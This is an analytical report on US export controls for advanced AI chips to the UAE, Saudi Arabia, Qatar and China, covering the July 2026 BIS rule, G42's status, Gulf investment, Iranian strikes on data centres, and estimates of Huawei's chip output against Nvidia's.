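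OpenAI's first American Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, making it one of the largest in the country. The full Emirati campus would be about four times as big. But the chips allowed under the November 2025 licence would fill only 7 to 10 per cent of Stargate UAE and 1.4 to 2 per cent of the campus. Even at the 100,000 chips a year that G42 wanted, filling the campus would take 17 to 25 years, several times the working life of a chip. Under the old licences, the campus could therefore reach its planned size only if American companies brought most of the chips themselves.

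### What the July 2026 rule provides

The Commerce Department changed the terms with a new rule in July 2026. Just Security describes "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42, while EnterpriseAM reports that the access expires on 6 April 2027. The rule itself, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), supports each account for some of the buyers.

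Moving the UAE into group A:5 did not in itself free the chips. BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE and then exempted particular recipients:

- Government agencies, including the armed forces, need no licence, and their exemption has no end date. It does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries need no licence, also without an end date.
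- G42 and Core42 need no licence until 6 April 2027.
- MGX still needs licences, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications that involve it.
- Other companies in the UAE need a licence, though they can apply to join the list.

The exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list. Microsoft, for instance, would need a licence to import chips for an unlisted Emirati bank to use. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out that, for most other sensitive goods, the rule widens the exceptions to licensing but leaves the underlying requirements in place.

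Just Security is right that the access is very broad while it lasts. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips and lists no security or reporting conditions like those in the November 2025 licence, though BIS's general controls on dangerous end uses and end users still apply. BIS expected the whole change to save about 50 licence applications a year and valued the saved paperwork at $950. Just Security also warned that ending the licences would end their limits on Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centres. BIS has since partly addressed this with a worldwide limit on such access, introduced in November 2026. Holland & Knight notes that the November 2026 rule, too, requires a licence for chips going to the UAE and exempts preapproved entities.

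EnterpriseAM gives the right date, 6 April, but it applies only to G42 and Core42, not to Emirati access as a whole. Becoming American also matters less than its account suggests. BIS's explanation of the rule says that the two companies must apply to keep their status if they have not become US companies by then, but the operative text doesn't mention nationality. It says that their approval expires on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS". G42 could therefore stay Emirati and keep its access if Washington agreed. If it became American, it would probably still need BIS to act, because American companies in the UAE must be on the list as well.

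The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on an application, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives no role to the Defense Department, which normally helps review export licences.

If its approval lapsed, G42 would keep the chips it had already installed. The American companies could still import chips for their own use, and the Emirati armed forces could buy their own. The deadline therefore threatens G42's ambition to own a great deal of compute more than it threatens the UAE's access to it. Because there is no cap, the deadline also gives G42 a reason to order as many chips as it can house before April. Washington also has a broader threat, because BIS could reverse the July rule the same way it made it, without public comment and with immediate effect.

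### Becoming an American company

Nobody outside the two governments seems to know what "U.S. companies" means here. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM they had never seen such language in a rule of this kind. The term might mean incorporating in an American state, selling a majority of the shares to Americans, or putting the sensitive parts of the business under a separate American board. G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Emirati officials have privately indicated that American investors would own most of the company.

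A majority sale would be a bigger concession than leaving Huawei. G42 sells "sovereign AI", which lets a government in the Middle East or Africa run its systems on G42's computers and keep legal control of them. The US Cloud Act of 2018 lets American investigators demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" this pitch. American ownership would also end the UAE's claim to have a major AI company that belongs to neither superpower.

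June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its present status without restructuring G42. She thinks the vagueness will last as long as Washington sees a commercial interest and no evidence of risk. The clause may be vague on purpose, since vagueness gives Washington a way out if chips reach China and something to trade in later negotiations. The Trump administration might also want a stake, like the one it took in the chipmaker Intel.

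### The case for the deal

The Emirati government presents the deal as an exchange between allies. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, its ambassador in Washington, Al Otaiba (2025), pointed to Emirati investment in American data centres, energy, chip factories and critical minerals. Some of the promised matching investment in the United States is under way. Core42 raised $550 million from HSBC in June 2026, is expanding a New York site from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis.

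Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that the United States must expand its total compute to stay ahead of China and that the Gulf offers a way to do so. In his view, American companies could serve Asia and Africa from there under rules that Washington approves, and other countries would have a reason to choose American technology over Chinese. He described the 35,000 chips as a modest number but thought the licence mattered because it created a procedure for larger sales. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that the July rule also creates revenue opportunities for American technology companies.

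Much of this is reasonable. A data centre in Abu Dhabi could serve customers in Nairobi or Mumbai faster than one in Texas because it is closer. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities against smuggling. The argument is weaker as a defence of the July terms, because Soliman wanted public security standards for trusted partners and the July rule contains none for the chips. When the rule came out, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, agreed that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but said this did not show that it could keep a data centre secure.

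### Why the terms became looser

The reasons BIS gives in the rule include the UAE's role in the American campaign against Iran (Operation Epic Fury), its status as a Major Defense Partner since 2024, its investments in the United States and its efforts to control exports. Other explanations centre on the money that Emirati investors have paid to a company founded by the president's family.

The UAE's support in the war with Iran best explains the timing of the rule. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. After the war began, Emirati officials went directly to the White House with a request they had been making in some form since the Biden administration. They argued that India had received better trade terms after it became a Major Defense Partner, and this time the White House was more receptive.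 The war also explains why the rule covers military goods as well as chips.

Investment pledges explain the events of 2025 better than those of 2026. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly authorised the earlier sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its pledges. But the $1.4 trillion pledge was more than a year old by July 2026, so it does not explain why the terms changed then. It may have helped make Washington want to reward the UAE.

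The payment to the Trump family's company is harder to assess. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the family's new cryptocurrency company. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. Democrats call the deal a serious conflict of interest, and one member of Congress said it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme. The White House has denied any conflict. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or the company's executives. He called the July rule one of the administration's most significant achievements.

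The reports establish a motive and a sequence of events, but they do not show that anyone exchanged chips for money. If the payment was meant to secure chips, it did not do so quickly, since G42 waited ten months for its first licence from the new administration. Humain, which Saudi Arabia founded only in May 2025, then got as many chips as G42. Neither fact rules out that the connection made officials more receptive in 2026. Before the November 2026 elections, Democratic lawmakers said they would investigate if they won control of Congress, and an investigation with access to internal messages might show whether there was an exchange.

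The explanations have different implications for leverage. If Washington loosened the terms to reward the UAE for help in the war, it got something it wanted in return and could stop granting such terms. If a private financial interest influenced the decision, the UAE would have had leverage over individual officials. It would still depend on American chips, but Washington would be less likely to use that dependence.

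### Did the buyer's bargaining power rise?

The UAE has given up less for each successive US concession, at least in public. To get chips from the Biden administration, G42 cut off its Chinese suppliers. In 2025 the UAE promised investments, and G42 accepted security and reporting conditions. In July 2026 the company was allowed to make unlimited purchases for nine months. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments in return and no visible concession over China or Russia, apart from the reported promise that G42 would become American. The theory of the obsolescing bargain predicts this pattern.

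But by July 2026, little of the sunk investment the theory relies on was in place. The campus was still under construction, G42 had its first batch of chips, and American developers had little there to depend on. The war had also made the Gulf a less attractive place to build, which should have weakened the UAE's position. Its bargaining power therefore seems to have come mostly from its military help and its money. The critics' prediction about reliance on foreign data centres will remain untested until Stargate UAE is running at scale.

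American companies may have given the UAE some leverage even before that. Several had planned data centres there and had to wait months for licences, so they stood to gain from the exemption. EnterpriseAM argues that Microsoft and Silver Lake, which both have influence in Washington, have a stake in keeping G42 supplied. Because both own part of G42, they could start lobbying before any chips arrived.

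Better evidence will come in April 2027. If American investors take control of G42 because Washington insisted on it, that would strongly support the defenders' view. If Washington asks for nothing in return for a renewal, that would fit the critics' account better, although the renewal might also be a further reward for the war.

### Emirati money in American AI companies

The UAE's investments in AI companies could also give it influence, even without chips or data centres. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and in February 2026 it co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic.

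A shareholder with a few per cent of the votes cannot choose the directors or set policy alone. But investors in private companies often negotiate further rights, such as a board seat, regular financial information or a veto over certain decisions. They can also decline to invest again, which is a serious threat to a company that needs tens of billions of dollars a year. A minority stake does not normally give the investor the model weights or a right to buy compute. The US government can review foreign investments that come with board seats or access to sensitive technical information.

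According to EnterpriseAM, Anthropic's IPO filing of 26 October 2026 does not disclose how much Gulf investors own, because none holds the 5 per cent that would require it, and the Gulf appears only in a note on where the securities can be marketed. Existing investors expected a valuation of $1.5 to $1.75 trillion, which would make a 5 per cent stake worth $75 to $88 billion. A fund could therefore own a stake worth tens of billions of dollars without appearing in the filing, though MGX's actual holding may be far smaller.

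EnterpriseAM suggests that such stakes give the Trump administration an incentive to keep allowing chip sales to the UAE, since AI companies are supporting the American stock market. This is plausible for future investment but less so for past investment, because a company that has sold shares to MGX keeps the money, and MGX would lower the price it received if it sold its shares in retaliation. A stock market listing should also make Anthropic less dependent on any single investor, because it could raise money from many others.

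The matching investment gives leverage to the US government as well as the Emirati one, because the Emirati assets are in the United States. In a serious dispute, Washington could freeze MGX's shares or shut Core42's site in New York.

### Data centres under fire

In March 2026 Iranian attacks hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE, damaging two of the company's data centre zones there. Amazon's facilities in Bahrain also went offline, and Iranian missiles hit them again in July after a ceasefire collapsed. In September Amazon said it could not restore data and other resources that customers had kept only in one of its Emirati zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guard has also threatened the Stargate campus in a video, although satellite images suggest that construction has continued.

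The attacks have probably hurt local customers more than Amazon. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that a large cloud company can move work from a damaged site to another country fairly easily, but a state that runs its own computers for banking or public services cannot. One remedy would be a "digital embassy", a data centre abroad that remains under the owner's laws. Estonia has kept copies of its main government databases in Luxembourg under this arrangement since 2019. The Emiratis have been prominent in discussions of digital embassies, but no Gulf state has one yet.

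Amazon's ability to move its work is also evidence against the critics' premise that American companies rely on the UAE. If these companies could lose their sites there and carry on elsewhere, an Emirati threat to close the sites would have given the UAE little leverage. A site training a frontier model would be harder to replace.

The war has also changed the economics. The Just Security article builds on a model of data centre costs that two of its authors had already published. The model suggests that a 100-megawatt site took about 22 months to connect in the UAE before the war, compared with two years in the United States. If the war adds a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs (excluding computing equipment) and annual insurance of 0.5 per cent of the capital investment, the return on an Emirati site would probably fall below that on an American one. This seems plausible,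 since the delay alone would make the Emirati site four months slower to connect than the American one, and war insurance on a $50 billion site would cost $250 million a year. But the comparison applies to an investor who is free to build in either country. An Emirati government that wants compute on its own territory may accept a lower return, as may an American company that can't get enough electricity at home.

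Companies are still building data centres in the Middle East. The region has about 1 gigawatt of capacity and another 2.2 gigawatts under construction, according to figures from the property firm JLL cited by EnterpriseAM. Soliman sees no reason for the war to stop construction and points out that Ukraine has kept building under Russian attack.

The record so far does not support the idea that Washington will defend places where American companies have invested heavily. Before the war, some observers thought the Gulf states wanted American data centres partly to secure this protection. The UAE at first lobbied the United States not to start the war, but its investments and the planned campus were not enough to prevent it. Iran then retaliated against the Gulf states and made data centres some of its first targets. The Revolutionary Guard claimed that it had struck an Amazon data centre in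 Bahrain because the site supplied intelligence to the US military. Whether or not that was true, the data centre seems to have become a target because it was American.

The United States fought alongside the UAE, but it already had military bases, oil routes and a defence partnership to protect there before the country had many AI chips, so the war does not show how much the data centres added to its reasons for fighting. The war has probably made the UAE more dependent on American air defence, which gives Washington more leverage, but Abu Dhabi has also gained some because the bases now matter more to Washington. A finished campus would give American companies more to lose in the UAE and might make Washington more willing to defend the country, but it would also be a more valuable target for Iran.

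## Saudi Arabia and Qatar

The Trump administration sees the Emirati chip deal as a way to keep China out of the Middle East, according to The Decoder's *USA approves billion-dollar Nvidia AI chip exports*. This reasoning largely assumes that a Gulf state that couldn't get American chips would have bought Chinese ones. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are better tests of that assumption than the UAE, because Chinese technology companies still do a good deal of business in both, while the UAE's G42 dropped Huawei before it had many American chips.

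### Humain's plans and its licence

Saudi Arabia's main buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. When Humain launched in May 2025, it and Nvidia planned up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, enough for several hundred thousand chips. In November, Humain announced it would buy 600,000 chips. According to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026), the Commerce Department licensed the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s a few hours later.

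The licence covered about 6 per cent of the 600,000 chips announced, but this overstates the gap. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) notes that Humain meant to spread the chips across Saudi Arabia and the United States. Chips installed in America need no export licence. If half were for American sites, the licence would cover about 12 per cent of the rest.

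Some chips have certainly arrived, but neither Humain nor the Commerce Department seems to have published a count. By September 2026, Humain was running a cloud service on Nvidia B300s and another system on AMD chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes plans for about 6,000 more B300s from the end of 2026 and about 21,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips from mid-2027. The Vera Rubin part of the plan is not final.

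Even this modest plan may exceed the licence. The 6,000 B300s would leave room for at most 29,000 GB300 equivalents, and the 21,000 Vera Rubin chips would exceed that if BIS counts each as more than about 1.4 GB300s. Humain will therefore probably need a new licence around mid-2027, unless the unnamed American customer for which it has reserved most of the Vera Rubin chips can get its own.

Humain's targets are much larger. It wants 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). At the conversion rates used above for the Emirati campus, 1.7 gigawatts would hold roughly 600,000 to 850,000 chips. The chips in the October plan would use 84 megawatts, or 5 per cent of the 2027 target. Humain also needs tenants to pay for the capacity. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, has signed a preliminary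 agreement for up to 50 megawatts from late 2027.

Humain has meanwhile put more emphasis on applying other companies' models. It has agreements with Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, and Adobe is moving some of its regional data-captioning work onto Qualcomm chips in Humain's computers. "Building AI infrastructure is only the starting point," Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said of the Adobe deal.

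The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still train their models largely on Nvidia chips but rely more on domestic chips to run them. A company that mostly runs existing models could therefore switch to Huawei's chips more easily than one that trains its own.

### What Chinese companies have sold abroad

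Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since September 2023. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent between them supply data centres, telecom networks and other systems across Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the UAE and Bahrain. So Gulf governments are willing to buy from China.

But a cloud service is a poor substitute for large numbers of AI chips. A ministry that stores its records with Huawei rents ordinary servers and software, so Huawei can serve many such customers with few AI chips. Humain, by contrast, wants tens of thousands of AI chips in its own buildings.

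Huawei's known offers of chips abroad have been small:

| Buyer | Date | Offer | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf and Southeast Asian buyers | 2025 | About 2,000 of Huawei's second-best chips | No completed sale reported |
| Egypt | August 2026 | 1,408 Ascend 950s, plus 600 that could be 950s or older 910Bs | No award reported |
| Malaysia | September 2026 | Ascend 910Cs, number unknown | Purchasing decision still open |

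*Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei offered only its second-best Ascend chip in 2025 because it could not make enough of the better 910C. By August 2026, Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal. It may have made sales that nobody has reported, but a large one would be hard to hide, and Huawei would have good reason to advertise it.

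The Egyptian bid included a 12-month building schedule. Stan estimates that all 2,008 Huawei chips together would be roughly as capable as a few hundred top Nvidia processors for training. If "a few hundred" means 300 to 500, one top Nvidia chip is worth about four to seven of Huawei's. Matching Humain's 35,000 licensed chips would then take between 140,000 and 235,000 Ascends, or 70 to 117 times the number in the Egyptian bid. The ratio is very rough, and Huawei's chips would probably compare better at running models.

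### The approval for Qatar

In November 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to authorise 300,000 chips for Qatar, more than eight times the number it licensed for Humain. Up to 100,000 of them are for the state company QAI. In early October, QAI was already installing AI chips with MEEZA, a Qatari data-centre company, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026).

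Accounts differ on who will own the data centres that receive the other 200,000. The Wall Street Journal describes them as owned by American companies, but the U.S. Department of Commerce says only that American companies will operate them. An operator need not own the building. Nebius, for example, plans to rent at a Saudi site where another company, DataVolt, will own and run the data centre. If a Qatari landlord owned the buildings and the power connections, an American operator would have less to lose in a dispute but also less control over the site.

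The department says the deal includes requirements on physical access, remote access and customer screening, and that BIS will monitor compliance. It has not published the detailed terms.

### What an American operator can do

Suppose that in 2028 Washington learns that a customer of a data centre in Doha is a front for a Chinese company. If an American company operates the site:

1. BIS contacts the company at its American headquarters. The company has to take this seriously because it could face fines and prosecution at home.
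2. Its engineers suspend the customer's account, probably the same day and without travelling to Qatar.
3. The company gives BIS its records of who the customer was and how much compute it used.
4. BIS decides whether the company may keep receiving chips.

If QAI operates the site, BIS must first ask QAI for help. The security terms and the November 2026 rule on remote access give BIS legal grounds to ask. But if QAI refuses, BIS can't suspend the account or read the logs. It can withhold the rest of the 100,000 chips and penalise QAI in other ways, but the installed chips will keep running. Inspectors need Qatar's permission to enter the country, whoever operates the site.

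BIS also relies on American operators elsewhere. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that companies with American headquarters are exempt from the new licence requirement for five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, as long as they report monthly. For these companies, BIS receives information after shipments instead of deciding on each one beforehand.

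Having an American company operate a site protects less well against seizure, because Qatar controls the police and the power supply at either kind of site. With some warning, the American operator could revoke passwords, delete model weights and destroy the encryption keys to its customers' data. Qatar would then have working chips without the models or data, and its engineers would have to install new software before using the chips. QAI's staff would presumably know how to do this, so the split between QAI and American operators is less of a safeguard than it looks.

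If an American company operates the chips in Qatar, Qatar could also threaten that company's computing capacity. At the power use per chip assumed for the Emirati campus, 200,000 chips would draw about 400 to 570 megawatts, less than half the planned capacity of OpenAI's site in Abilene. Qatar's leverage would depend on whether several companies share that capacity or one uses it all to train a model. The Commerce Department has not said which companies will operate the sites.

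### A licence or a standing status

The UAE now has a standing status, while Humain still depends on a licence that Washington can revoke for a specific product or user. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that the licence "may be ephemeral".

A licence gives a government more leverage than standing status does. It covers a fixed quantity, so the buyer has to apply again for more, and no further chips ship unless officials approve them. A buyer with standing status keeps receiving chips until officials decide to halt shipments, which they may be reluctant to do to an ally. A licence is also easier to use against a single company, so Washington could punish Humain without changing the terms for the rest of Saudi Arabia.

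Revoking a licence mostly affects chips that haven't arrived, so the threat of revocation is strongest when a buyer has paid for buildings and is still waiting for chips. Humain, with its very large building plans, is close to that position.

The uncertainty may make it harder for Humain to raise money even if Washington never revokes anything. Humain wants to rely less on its shareholder's money and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion for a Saudi data-centre fund. Investors will presumably want to know where the chips are coming from. Humain therefore has reason both to comply with American terms and to look for a second supplier.

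Humain can't control American politics either. Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia in November 2026, though the company later reappointed him. Hancock reports that the turmoil gave lawmakers a new argument for tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told her that Nvidia would probably honour its Gulf contracts but focus more on compliance.

Qatar's approval falls between a standing status and Humain's licence. It sets a maximum and an end date, which a standing status need not have, but it would allow far more chips than Humain's licence. If the Commerce Department authorises the chips in instalments and makes each one conditional on Qatar's compliance with the terms of the last, it will keep much of the leverage that a licence gives. If it authorises them all at once, Qatar will have less reason to comply until it needs replacement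 chips.

### What Washington asked for

The publicly known requests are mostly for money and security. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised Saudi Arabia's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion during the visit to Washington that coincided with Humain's licence, according to Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025). Humain also accepted unpublished security conditions, as G42 did. Qatar had agreed in May 2025 to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion.

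There is little evidence so far that either country has delivered the money. Humain's 600,000-chip plan included sites in the United States, but that doesn't show that Humain has invested there, and neither government seems to have published a tally of what Saudi Arabia has spent. The Qatari figure is more than five times the country's annual output, so it must cover many years or include much besides new investment. The AI pact calls for "reciprocal investments", but the Qatari report relayed by Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* gives no sums, locations or timetable.

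Qatar has given Washington some diplomatic support. It joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, in January 2026. It signed a declaration with the group's other members on 15 November and a memorandum on critical minerals alongside the AI pact. These commitments probably required little of Qatar. Their value to Washington will depend on whether Qatar later turns down a Chinese offer because of them.

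Washington seems to have obtained fewer concessions on China from Saudi Arabia and Qatar than from G42. Saudi Arabia has not expelled Huawei Cloud since Humain received its licence, and the Commerce Department's announcement of the Qatar deal doesn't mention China. The unpublished terms may be stricter. They might, for instance, keep Chinese equipment out of the buildings that hold American chips, which would protect the chips but leave Chinese companies elsewhere in the country.

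### Would they have bought Chinese chips?

In May 2025 Saudi Arabia and Qatar could not have bought Huawei chips on anything like the scale they wanted. Humain's first plan called for "several hundred thousand" chips over five years, or perhaps 60,000 a year if that means about 300,000 in total. Huawei was then offering about 2,000 of its second-best chips to buyers across two regions. Even if Humain had bought all of them, it would have had less than 1 per cent of the computing power it planned to buy in one year.

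Evidence from the preceding years supports the same conclusion. Washington had blocked large chip exports to the Gulf, which gave the Gulf states a strong reason to turn to Huawei, yet no report shows that any of them bought its AI chips in bulk. They may have been waiting for Washington to relent, as it did, and might have behaved differently if they had expected a permanent refusal. American officials also warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend 910C anywhere could violate US export rules, which made buying Chinese chips riskier.

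By late 2026 Huawei had better chips to offer, but they were in short supply. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* reports that production of the Ascend 950 line is limited. Huawei has raised the price of one version by 60 per cent, and DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia. On the rough ratio above, replacing the chips covered by Humain's licence would take about as many as DeepSeek's project. Beijing might still order Huawei to supply a Gulf customer first for political reasons.

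Huawei could more plausibly supply a few thousand chips for a smaller national project, and even that possibility seems to prompt the US government to respond. After Huawei's bid in Egypt, the State Department tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Two weeks after the news broke, Egypt announced a data centre that would use Nvidia technology, starting at 20 megawatts (Khaleej Times, *Egypt to build its first large-scale AI data centre using Nvidia technology*, 2026). In Malaysia, the United States offered $50 million towards the project for which the Malaysian government had been considering Huawei (The Business Times, *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*).

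These events suggest that a buyer can gain some leverage from a Chinese offer it may never accept, though they don't prove that Huawei's bids caused the American offers. elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA* found no public record of a formal American bid in Egypt, and other companies are building the data centre announced there. A Gulf government could gain leverage in the same way, and American officials make this easier when they repeat that it would otherwise turn to China.

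The claim becomes more plausible towards the end of the decade. Huawei plans to release two versions of the Ascend 960 in 2027, both ahead of its original schedule, and the 970 in 2028. It says each generation will double the computing power of the last. A 970 would then have four times the power of a 950. Between 100,000 and 170,000 of them could match 100,000 of today's top Nvidia chips, the most that QAI may receive. DeepSeek is now planning an order of roughly that size.

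Huawei's roadmap gives release dates but no export quantities, and a chip can be released before Huawei has enough to export. The 910C already existed in 2025, but Huawei had too few to offer abroad. Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»* adds that Huawei admits its production capacity is still limited, and that the chips it is developing are individually weaker than Nvidia's best today. Nvidia will also have improved its own chips by 2028. A Gulf company that wanted to train frontier models would probably still prefer to wait for American chips, while one that mainly ran existing models might accept Huawei's.

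Defenders could therefore make a better argument than the one about 2025. They could say that if Huawei will be a serious competitor in 2028, Washington should sell now, while it can still set conditions and before the buyers' engineers learn to work with Chinese chips. It is uncertain how far this would tie the buyers to American suppliers, because Humain already uses chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, and its engineers are used to working with more than one kind. Qatar's approval runs through 2028, and Washington may have to negotiate the next one against a competitor that can deliver.

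## China

China is the buyer most likely to build the technology without American help. It has Huawei and several smaller chip designers, factories that can make fairly advanced chips, and developers whose models compete with American ones. But the claim that China "would build it anyway" could refer to its chips, the total compute it can assemble, or its models, and the claim is much stronger for models than for compute.

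### How much compute Huawei can make

The Trump administration decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, partly because it thought Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, disputes that assessment of Huawei. McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company was likely to make by the TPP of each chip, taking performance figures from the companies' published plans. Because Huawei's production is harder to know, he used a median case, based on the high end of public estimates, and an aggressive case that doubled it. For Nvidia, he assumed growth of 50 per cent a year, slower than in 2025.

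| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, aggressive case | about 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share is under 3 per cent and falls to 1 per cent by 2027. Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but its share falls in both cases because Nvidia's chips improve quickly and Huawei's don't. The Ascend 950, which Huawei introduced in 2026, has a lower TPP than its predecessor, the 910C.

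The aggressive case turned out to be about right for 2025. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* gives a projection of 805,000 chips by the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million, midway between McGuire's two cases. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million. The average Huawei chip in that mix is worth about 0.59 of an H100, and the average Nvidia chip about 3.9. So:

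Huawei's output = 1.5 million × 0.59 ≈ 0.88 million H100 equivalents

Nvidia's output = 5.9 million × 3.9 ≈ 23 million H100 equivalents

That puts Huawei at just under 4 per cent of Nvidia, or at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Two analyses with different production models agree closely on 2026. Both rely on the chips' advertised performance, though, and Huawei's chips probably perform worse in practice because its software is less mature.

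Huawei's position looks better by some other measures. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips tie on how much data they can move to and from memory per dollar, which often matters more for running a model than for training one. Huawei also connects very large numbers of chips to make up for each chip's weakness. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that its networking technology will soon support clusters of up to 100,000 chips. However, Huawei's 384-chip system draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. China has plenty of electricity, so this may not hold it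 back much.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take nearly the whole market. Both claims could be true without contradicting McGuire. If Nvidia sells almost nothing in China, Chinese companies can have 90 per cent of sales while their customers remain badly short of chips. Xu concedes that Huawei can't meet demand even in China.

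China has other chip designers besides Huawei, but their production plans can't simply be added to Huawei's. Cambricon, for example, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that it needs factory capacity at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which Huawei also uses. McGuire leaves out the smaller American suppliers as well, and thinks that including every supplier would widen the American lead. He estimates that Google's chips alone added about a third to Nvidia's total in 2025.

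### Lithography, yield and memory

Chip factories use light to print circuits on silicon wafers, a process called lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which can print finer lines, but export controls keep them out of China. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC therefore has to expose the same layer several times with older machines, which is slower, more expensive and more prone to error. Its best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage until 2030, since China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

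A designer can partly compensate by making the piece of silicon, called a die, larger. But larger dies have lower yield, which is the share that work. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the chance that a die escapes them all shrinks exponentially with its area. Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137-square-millimetre phone chip from Huawei, assuming that 70 per cent of the dies work. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of:

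0.70^(800/137) ≈ 0.12

Only 12 per cent of the dies would work. The same formula gives 18 per cent for a 665-square-millimetre die, the size in the Ascend 910C, and 35 per cent for a 400-square-millimetre die, the size in the 950. This probably explains why Huawei made the dies smaller in its newer chip, even though doing so reduced performance somewhat. However, the 70 per cent figure is an assumption, and SMIC doesn't publish its real yields.

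The tightest constraint in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which consists of memory dies stacked beside the processor to feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies and one American company make most of the world's supply, and the United States restricted sales to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled some 13 million stacks by then, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Of the chips Epoch expects Huawei to make that year, about a third would contain stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, half would use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can supply, and only about 240,000 would use Chinese HBM.

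If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so the overall gap is about 200-fold. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11-fold, but Nvidia gets 9 times as much compute per gigabyte, so the overall gap is still about 100-fold. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

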